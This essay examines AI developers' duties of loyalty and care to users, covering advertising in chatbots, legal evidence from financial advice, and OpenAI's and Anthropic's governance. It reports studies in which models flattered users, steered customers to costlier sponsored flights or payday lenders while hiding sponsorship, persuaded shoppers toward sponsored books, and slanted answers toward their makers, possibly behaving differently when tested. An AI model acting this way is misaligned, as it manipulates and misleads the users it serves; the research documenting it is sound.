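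An episode at OpenAI shows why the distinction between care and loyalty matters. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its protection against flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. By Lange's classification, this was mainly a failure of care. It would have been disloyal if OpenAI had recognised the problem and kept the update because people were using ChatGPT more.

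Another approach is to build loyalty into the model itself. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) proposes this for AI that reads brain signals, using a "guardian" model, training methods and outside oversight. Such a system could respond before a user knew she had made a decision, so she couldn't supervise it. Lange would accept that a technical correction can improve a model's answers, but he points out that the developer would still have the same interest in engagement when making its next decision.

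### The Stanford list for AI agents

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for companies whose agents act for users:

1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
2. Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use.
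4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

Their example of the problem is Amazon. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, Amazon combined it with other features in "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on a customer's whole shopping history. Amazon has a reason to favour its own products and advertisers, and doesn't tell users how the agent weighs them against alternatives.

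The researchers argue that disclosure alone wouldn't solve this, because a user can't judge options the agent never showed her. The third obligation also goes further than many privacy policies. If a company mined its agent's purchases for information about competitors, the researchers would treat it like a lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets.

This list is easier to follow than Lange's, partly because it covers less. It applies only to delegated tasks, so it would not have helped Replika's users. Most of it could also go into a contract. For example, a company could promise in its terms to disclose every referral fee, and an auditor could check whether it did.

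The two lists are compatible. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a "loyalty two-step" in which a general rule against conflicts comes first and specific duties for each field follow, which is how trust law already works.

### Advertising

These conflicts became more pressing when companies began to sell advertising in AI products. In May 2025, Google put advertisements on desktop computers in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in January 2026 OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). OpenAI extended them to 31 European markets in August (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*). On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to independent audits and requires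 OpenAI to address risks to consumers.

According to the marketing blog Goodie, OpenAI places advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and calls one of its principles "answer independence". This is an attempt to neutralise the conflict of interest and, if it works, advertisers pay for screen space without influencing the advice.

Researchers have mostly tested what happens without that separation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the job of booking flights for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. Hidden instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random.

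Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight in over half of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a separate test, they often brought up a sponsored flight when the customer had already chosen another, and about 65% of the time they didn't make clear that it was sponsored.

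These results show that a company's suggestion can be enough to make an assistant act against its user's interests, but not that any developer trains its models to be disloyal. Adding another instruction doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, most improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

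Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older ones from OpenAI. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but the rate fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Asking for a table takes very little effort, but people will do it only if they suspect a problem, and it doesn't help someone who has no better option to compare. When the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders and a user described money troubles, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials.

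Labels may not protect people either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
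| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% |

The difference between the third and fourth rows was not statistically significant. The first two rows are reassuring about advertisements that stay outside the conversation, because the books' placement made little difference until the chatbot argued for them. It is less clear that the persuasion left people worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that when participants could swap their book for a dollar, those whom the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly more likely to do so. They might therefore have no loss to claim in contract law, but a breach of loyalty doesn't require a loss.

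ChatGPT's tone makes it more important to separate answers from advertisements. In the Netherlands, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's products 117 real shopping questions, three times each. ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A user could reasonably take such wording for personal advice.

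### Favouring the company that made the model

A developer's own interests can also affect answers when no sponsor is paying. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

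In another test, a user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about an Anthropic offer, which most of the other models almost never did. The researchers developed many of their tests on Claude, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

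A larger study, *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), found the same problem at more companies. It asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. On a scale where 1 would mean that a model was always favourable about its own maker and never about the others, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no significant bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the other four companies, the newest model was the least biased, perhaps because the companies are improving or because newer models more often recognise when they are being tested.

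Nobody outside these companies knows the cause. Each company may have deliberately trained its models to protect the company, or done so by accident, for example by training on documents its employees wrote. The difference would matter to a prosecutor, but under the duty of care, the developer should test for the bias and correct it in either case.

An individual user can't detect a bias this small, because it shows up only when researchers compare thousands of answers. Auditors also need to test the product people use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website and the version OpenAI sells to programmers shared, on average, only 12% of the source websites they displayed when asked the same question moments apart.

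Finke and Casper suggest that developers state publicly that their models should be impartial about the company that made them, and train the models to disclose this conflict of interest when it arises. Both steps would help, though Claude Fable 5 often disclosed its conflict and still gave slanted answers.

### Users who endanger others

Loyalty normally means not putting a third party's interests ahead of the beneficiary's, but it doesn't require human fiduciaries to disregard serious harm to others. A lawyer may not help a client commit a crime, and American professional rules generally let her reveal a client's secrets to prevent a death. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. If an AI developer's duty of loyalty had similar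 limits, it would not require an assistant to help a stalker find his former partner's new address.

Lange similarly allows a developer to change an assistant to prevent abuse or protect third parties, provided that safety is its real reason. A company that blocks questions about making explosives meets this condition because it is protecting the public. The condition is important because a company could easily use safety as an excuse to protect itself, for example by blocking questions about its own lawsuits.

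Cases are harder when the user wants something legal. A man might ask for help persuading his elderly mother to sign over her house. If he has a fair reason, a loyal assistant should help him make his case but not help him frighten her, and a list of banned topics wouldn't reliably separate the two. A contract term works better for confidentiality. Users should know in advance whether the company will report a threat, to whom, and how serious it must be, and they can learn more about this from a written rule than from a general promise to balance everyone's interests. Other laws would still need to protect the mother and the former partner, who aren't parties to the contract.

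### Users with opposed interests

Trust law has long dealt with beneficiaries whose interests conflict. A trustee may have to choose investments for both a widow who needs income now and children who will inherit what is left. The trustee owes them a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman explain that she doesn't have to treat them equally, but her own interests or favouritism must not influence how she balances theirs.

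One developer might run both agents in a negotiation between the buyer and seller of a used car. If the seller would accept $7,000 and the buyer would pay $9,000, any price in between suits both. A developer that earns 5% of the price would gain $100 by pushing it from the bottom of that range to the top, but doing so would breach its duty of loyalty. A price of $8,500 would not by itself be a breach, and neither person could tell from the price alone whether the agents had been impartial.

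When an AI negotiates for both a buyer and a seller, two contract terms would protect them better than impartiality would. The developer could promise never to use what one user tells it when acting for another, which would protect each person's price limit. It could also charge a flat fee, so that it would have no reason to push the price up. An auditor could verify both terms. Impartiality would still matter for decisions that affect all users at once, such as how cautious to make an assistant that both teenagers and doctors use.

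### Monitoring and privacy

Lange's duty of care and the Stanford rule on data can conflict. Lange wants developers to look for harm that users can't see in themselves. But where the Stanford rule applies, a developer would need a user's informed consent to scan her conversations for signs of delusion, because scanning isn't part of carrying out her instructions. Lange acknowledges that a duty to know gives the developer more power over users. He would allow a design that limits monitoring to protect privacy, but not one chosen to avoid finding out about harm.

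False positives are a reason for caution about acting on individual cases. If 10,000 of an assistant's ten million users were developing a serious problem, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 people correctly and 99,900 incorrectly. About 92% of the people flagged would not have the problem, and contacting their families or the police would do a great deal of damage. The monitor could still be useful for comparing groups. If the flagged share doubled after an update, the developer would have good reason to investigate the update, and could do so without identifying anyone.

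A contract term would protect privacy better than an open-ended duty. It could specify what the company scans for, who may read flagged conversations and when the company must delete them, and it could ban using the results for advertising. But it would be a worse way to determine what to scan for, because few people drafting terms in 2022 would have thought to list delusions that a chatbot reinforces.

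### Changes for the user's own good

Lange argues that a developer can wrong its users by improving their assistant. He imagines a company that decides people would be better off with an assistant that argues with them more. It expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. The update overrides the settings of users who had set up their assistants to work differently. Although the company has been loyal and candid, Lange thinks it has breached good faith, because signing up for an assistant doesn't authorise the developer to impose its own view of how people should live. He compares the company to a trustee who invests well but lets her political beliefs determine the investments.

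Others think a fiduciary should sometimes correct people's choices. Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a company entrusted with people's data may have a duty to be more patient on their behalf than they are themselves, much as an investment adviser urges a client to save. Unlike the client, who can ignore the adviser and spend the money, a user can't keep an assistant that its developer has replaced.

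OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update was also a change for users' own good, and some of them may have enjoyed the flattery. Lange's theory can justify the withdrawal because the flattery was itself a breach that OpenAI had to correct. His rule therefore depends on evidence: if monitoring shows that a feature is harming people, the duty of care requires the developer to act, but if the developer merely disapproves of how people use it, users should have a choice.

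A specific contract term would handle most of these cases better than a judge inquiring into the company's motives. The company could promise to keep the previous version available for six months after any major change to an assistant's character, and to preserve users' own settings, with an exception for serious safety faults. Replika did something similar after its users protested, letting people who had joined before February 2023 return to the earlier version. Because running two versions costs money, a company would be tempted to call every unpopular feature a safety fault. The term would therefore still need a duty of good faith, but only for judging whether the company had used the exception honestly.

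## Do legal duties and binding contracts make people more trustworthy?

A duty of loyalty is worth having only if it changes what developers do. No American court appears to have imposed one on an AI company, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Economists have compared financial advisers who owe their clients a fiduciary duty with advisers who don't. Other researchers have run experiments on disclosing conflicts of interest and setting an enforceable minimum, two possible substitutes for such a duty.

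### Financial advisers

Americans who want help with their retirement savings can go to a registered investment adviser or a broker, and many don't know the difference. Registered advisers are fiduciaries under federal law. Brokers usually earn commissions, and for decades the main federal standard required them only to recommend "suitable" products. If two products suited a client, a broker could sell her the more expensive one because it paid him more.

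Sales of variable annuities illustrate this conflict. A customer gives an insurer money to invest in funds and can later draw an income that depends on how the funds perform. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling annuities with higher expenses. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors' interests.

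In 2016, the US Department of Labor moved to hold brokers who advised on retirement savings to a fiduciary standard. Afterwards, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, and sales in general became more sensitive to expenses.

That is a big effect for a rule that never fully came into force. Parts of it applied from June 2017, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018, so much of the change must have come from companies preparing for a duty they expected. But Egan and colleagues compare the market before and after the proposal, so other events in those years could account for part of the fall.

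The rule also did more than set a standard of loyalty. To keep paying commissions on many retirement accounts, a firm would have had to promise in a written contract to act in the client's best interest, and the contract could not have barred clients from suing as a group. The study can't show whether brokers were responding to the duty, the threat of lawsuits, or both.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) avoids the problem of timing by comparing annuity sales on either side of state borders. Courts in only some states treat brokers as fiduciaries. Registered advisers owe the duty in every state, so their sales showed how much the two sides differed for other reasons. Clients' risk-adjusted returns were about a quarter of a percentage point a year higher where brokers owed the duty, or about $250 a year on $100,000 of savings.

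A duty could produce this result in two ways. It could make bad advice more expensive to give, because a client might sue over it. Or it could raise the fixed costs of doing business, such as compliance staff and record-keeping, so that some firms leave and average advice improves only because of which firms remain. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both effects mattered. In their simulations of stricter duties, each increase in strictness improved the advice, but these results depend on their model of the market, so they are weaker evidence than the border comparison.

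The two studies used quite different methods, and both found that clients got better products when disloyalty carried a legal risk. That is mostly what a client needs, though neither study shows that the brokers became more honest people.

### Disclosure instead of a duty

A company that doesn't want a duty of loyalty can offer to disclose its conflicts of interest instead. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence against relying on disclosure. In its experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in full, 147 students each played one of two roles. Estimators guessed the value of coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for closer guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and gave each estimator a suggested value.

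Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases, a note in large type under the advice disclosed this incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
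| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50, so the estimators didn't correct enough despite the warning. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure because they may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

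The experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, which sometimes made inflated advice more accurate than honest advice. This is why the first two columns show almost the same error. The difference in estimators' earnings also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which participants judged more accurately, and kept each adviser with the same client for four rounds. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. A later replication again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but found little or no effect on clients' estimates. Even so, across the two studies combined, clients ended up with less money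 when the adviser disclosed.

Students playing a role in an experiment have no professional norms to uphold, and Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that advisers' norms can reverse the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Disclosure made laypeople more biased when they played financial advisers, a job in which they thought self-interest was normal, and less biased when they played medical advisers. Among real financial and medical professionals, it typically reduced bias. Sah argues that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of whatever norm they already hold.

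Cain and Banker (2020) reply that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most biased doctors believe their own advice, and neither the doctors nor their patients can tell how much to discount it. The disagreement is partly about which situations are typical. The reply is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a model can favour its maker even if nobody at the company intended it to.

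Even people who understand a warning may not act on it. In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Their estimates shifted strongly toward the suggestion, and warning them that it came from someone trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference. This fits the e-book experiment, in which "Sponsored" labels did little to protect shoppers from a persuasive chatbot.

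Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, that disclosure can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice even as they trust it less, because refusing now means openly denying the adviser her commission. A user is unlikely to feel this pressure with a shopping assistant, but she might with a companion app that told her it depended on her subscription.

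Results outside the laboratory are less dramatic. For *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021), Rose, Sah and colleagues sent patients letters about their doctors' financial ties to industry. Patients learned from the letters, but the researchers doubt that disclosure can get patients to allow for a doctor's possible bias when making decisions.

Public disclosure can also change the behavior of the person disclosing, whatever the client does with the information. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews research on laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic. The federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies then paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who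 had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Publicity seems to have discouraged the doctors with the least at stake, so it may do less to restrain a company whose conflict of interest is its main source of income.

### Does an enforceable minimum drive out goodwill?

May worried that professionals who think in contractual terms do only what the fee covers. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested a similar idea. One player, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who got two points for every point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. If agents were purely selfish, they would give nothing unless a minimum was imposed, and then give exactly that minimum, so the principal would always earn more points by imposing one.

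| Minimum available to the principal | Average gift if the principal imposed it | Average gift if the principal left the choice free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as distrust. The lowest minimum reduced giving the most, because it offended people while guaranteeing very little. A minimum of 20 points guaranteed nearly enough to make up for the offence.

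Later experiments suggest the result is less general. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the two weaker versions four times and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were mostly too small to outweigh the benefits of control. In another experiment, the hidden cost appeared again but disappeared when the minimum applied to both players, so people seem to object more to being singled out than to having rules.

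A contract can also affect how people interpret good behaviour. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan in which people cooperated under binding contracts, but their trust dropped when the researchers removed the contracts. Trust held up better among people who had started with non-binding agreements. The article gives the example of two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting manufacturing process. If the agreement is binding, each company can put the other's restraint down to the contract, and so learns little about whether the other can be trusted.

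This finding is about trust, not trustworthiness. If users trust a developer less because a contract obliges it to behave well, they may be judging the evidence correctly. The loss of trust matters mainly in situations the contract doesn't cover, because users then have no idea what the developer will do.

*Norms and Contracting* (Kessler and Leider, 2012) gives the best evidence in favour of unenforceable promises. Before playing several games, pairs of people could make a "handshake agreement" to take whatever action was best for both together, with no penalty for breaking it. These agreements improved conduct substantially in every game, and adding an enforceable minimum often brought little extra benefit. The minimum also did less harm than the earlier experiment would suggest, perhaps because the players had agreed on it instead of one imposing it on the other.

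### Contracts between companies

Companies that do business with each other usually rely on both contracts and trust, and researchers have argued for decades over whether one weakens the other. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports on a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger that found that they work together. A detailed contract specifies who does what, which leaves less to argue about. A 2015 meta-analysis by Cao and Lumineau, a statistical summary of many earlier studies, similarly found that contracts and trust between firms mostly complement each other.

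This evidence differs in kind from the laboratory results it seems to contradict. Much of the research on firms relies on surveys of existing relationships. Companies that trust each other may be more willing to spend months drafting a detailed contract, in which case trust would lead to the contract rather than the reverse. Firms also negotiate their terms, whereas the experiment imposed a minimum on the agents.

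The terms of a contract also matter. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, treats the debate as one about how contracts and trust influence each other. An analysis of 102 business disputes suggests why the answers vary. It separated clauses that control the other side, such as penalties and inspection rights, from clauses that coordinate the work, such as procedures for sharing information. Control clauses increased firms' confidence in each other's competence but reduced their confidence in each other's goodwill and made them less likely to continue working together after a dispute. Coordination clauses increased confidence in competence and made continuing more likely. Imbert, in *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, describes how research has shifted from whether a contract exists to what it contains, and still considers the effects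 uncertain.

A hospital negotiating with a developer could use this distinction. A clause on how they will report dangerous faults to each other probably helps the relationship, while a large penalty for each late report may harm it. The hospital may still want the penalty if it cares more about prompt reports than about the developer's goodwill.

### From advisers to AI developers

In one respect, the finance studies apply to AI better than the experiments do, because companies made many of the decisions studied. A brokerage decides which annuities to offer and how to pay its staff, and it weighs legal risk against commission much as a developer would weigh it against engagement. An imposed minimum can make individuals resentful, but a board that learns of a new legal requirement will ask its lawyers what compliance costs.

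Some of the people who train AI models chose their employer because of its promises about safety. If a law reduced their work to completing a checklist, they might stop looking for problems that the checklist leaves out. No experiment has tested this at an AI company. Laboratory results suggest that the danger is greatest with a token requirement, which signals distrust and guarantees almost nothing.

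Sah's result is harder to apply to AI engineers. Doctors and financial professionals learn from their training and professional bodies to put clients first, so disclosure reminds them of a norm they already hold. AI engineers have no comparable licence or code, and they never meet the user. Disclosure could easily affect them as it did the students, who felt it was acceptable to take advantage of a client who had been warned. An engineer might feel justified in training an assistant to recommend sponsored hotels because the company's website mentions commissions.

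Scale has mixed effects. The handshake agreements worked between two people who had each agreed to a particular action, but when a developer makes a pledge to the public, no one agrees to do anything in return. The players also had only a few dollars at stake, not the profit from an early release, and AI companies have kept their voluntary pledges much less reliably than the players kept theirs. However, if a legal duty did change a developer's decision, the benefit would spread faster than it could in finance, because a developer can change its assistant's behaviour for every user with one update, while a brokerage has to change the habits of thousands of brokers.

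The biggest difference between brokers and chatbots is how easily anyone can detect a breach. An annuity has published expenses and a known commission, so a lawyer can show years later that a broker sold a client the worse product. A chatbot's recommendation can't be checked this way unless somebody keeps the conversation and knows what the assistant would have said without the conflict of interest. The sums also differ. A quarter of a percentage point a year on $100,000 comes to about $2,500 over ten years, even without compounding. If a shopping assistant steers each user into overpaying by $3, more than 800 users would have to discover it and sue together to reach the same amount.

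Brokers may have changed their behaviour partly because they could be sued. A developer that didn't expect users to sue and win would have less reason to change, whatever the law called its duty. A statute that required loyalty but provided no way to find out what the models recommend can't be relied on to reduce disloyal recommendations by 52%. Regular tests of the models could provide some of that evidence.

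A duty would also raise fixed costs, as it did for brokers. A large developer could pay for monitoring, outside reviewers and lawyers with a tiny share of its revenue, but a five-person company with a companion app might have to close. In the annuity market, clients' returns improved even though the duty made it more expensive to stay in business. The effect on AI users would depend on which companies left. Users would benefit if careless companion apps closed, but they could be worse off if the market lost the small rivals that keep a dominant developer's prices and terms in check.

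## Who can enforce a developer's duties to the public?

The investors in the annuity studies could threaten to sue because they were clients, but many of the people AI could harm most are not clients of any developer. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, or a developer loses control of a model, most of the victims may never have used the developer's products. They can sue once they are hurt, and a state can sue a company that deceives consumers, but neither kind of suit gives the public much influence over the risks a developer takes beforehand.

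OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a duty to the public into their corporate structures. OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A separate trust elects most of its board. These structures create duties to a purpose rather than to customers, so the strength of those duties depends on who has the right to sue when a company neglects its purpose and whether they have a reason to.

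### Charitable trusts

In a charitable trust, someone holds property for a purpose that benefits the public, such as medical research. Unlike a private trust, a charitable trust usually has no beneficiaries who can hold the trustee to account. If a trustee spends a cancer research fund on personal expenses, everyone who might one day get cancer has lost something, but courts won't let all of them sue, so the state's attorney general sues on the public's behalf. Similar rules apply to charities that are nonprofit corporations, whose directors must use the charity's assets for its stated purposes.

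A few other people can sue to enforce a charity's duties. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's supreme court let a minority of a medical college's trustees sue the majority for abandoning the college's purpose. A donor who attached conditions to a gift can sometimes enforce them, and California's attorney general can authorise an outsider to sue in the public's name. Someone who merely hopes to benefit from a charity's work generally cannot sue.

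### Musk v. Altman

The best-known attempt to hold an AI developer to a charitable purpose came from a donor, Elon Musk. He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California in August 2024.

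The jury heard two claims against them, breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm and had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to turn over up to $150 billion in gains to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

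On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, so the events before August 2021 were crucial. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019.

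The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

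OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, since he had founded xAI before he sued. A donor who owns a rival company has interests that can conflict with the public's, although a donor without that commercial motive might not have paid for the case. California's attorney general, who declined to join the suit, has ten years to bring a charitable trust claim.

### What OpenAI agreed with two states

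In late 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

OpenAI completed a different restructuring that October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, and its share has since fallen to 22.5%. It controls the company through a special right to appoint the directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

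Delaware's attorney general issued a statement that she did not object to the restructuring, based on commitments OpenAI had made to her. California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The main safety terms are:

- On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards. It can also halt the release of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
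- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may observe the company's board meetings.
- Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first term is unusually strict. If releasing a model early would earn OpenAI an extra $400 million, its directors may not count that money in favour of the release when they decide whether it is safe. However, OpenAI decides in the first instance which questions are about safety.

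The attorneys general could readily enforce the terms about structure, because they can check whether OpenAI gave them notice, whether the committee exists and who sits on each board. If OpenAI abolished the committee, they could ask a court to restore it. They also supervise the Foundation as a charity, so they can demand its records and sue its directors for misusing its assets, which include its power over the company's board.

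Attorneys general would find it much harder to challenge a decision to release a particular model. The committee can stop a release, but it doesn't have to do so every time an outside expert disagrees. An attorney general would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had acted disloyally or hadn't taken their responsibilities seriously. Most of those directors can also serve on the company's board, where they hear the commercial case for a release from colleagues they know well.

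Members of the public almost certainly can't enforce the agreements themselves. The Supreme Court refused to let health facilities sue over the government's drug pricing agreements, which suggests that a court would reject a suit by members of the public here too. If an attorney general decides to do nothing, voters can elect a new one, but a court is very unlikely to order the attorney general to sue.

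### How a public benefit corporation works

The attorneys general have a role at OpenAI because it has a charity's assets to protect. Anthropic was never a charity, and its duty to the public comes from the Delaware law on public benefit corporations. That law requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the purpose in its charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

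Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh a takeover offer against the company's purpose. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on the difference this can make. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to run the company when he offered to buy it in 2022, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties.

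Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have a great deal of freedom in how they balance shareholders' interests against the public's. They meet the statute's requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. A board could probably satisfy the law either by delaying a model for a year to test it or by releasing it tomorrow because people need the medical advice it gives. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it can choose how to measure its progress.

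Directors must consider the people their company affects, but under the statute they owe those people no duty. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth, whichever is less.

A stock market listing can therefore greatly reduce the stake a shareholder needs. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, and 2% of that is $30 billion. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, so a stake worth $2 million is now enough. That is 22,495 shares at the 20 November closing price of $88.91, reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

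OpenAI is still private. In June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 but hadn't decided when to sell shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If OpenAI is worth about $800 billion, the figure Daily Journal gives, its shareholders need to hold roughly $16 billion of its shares to sue. Microsoft holds more than enough, but it is unlikely to sue OpenAI for caring too much about profit.

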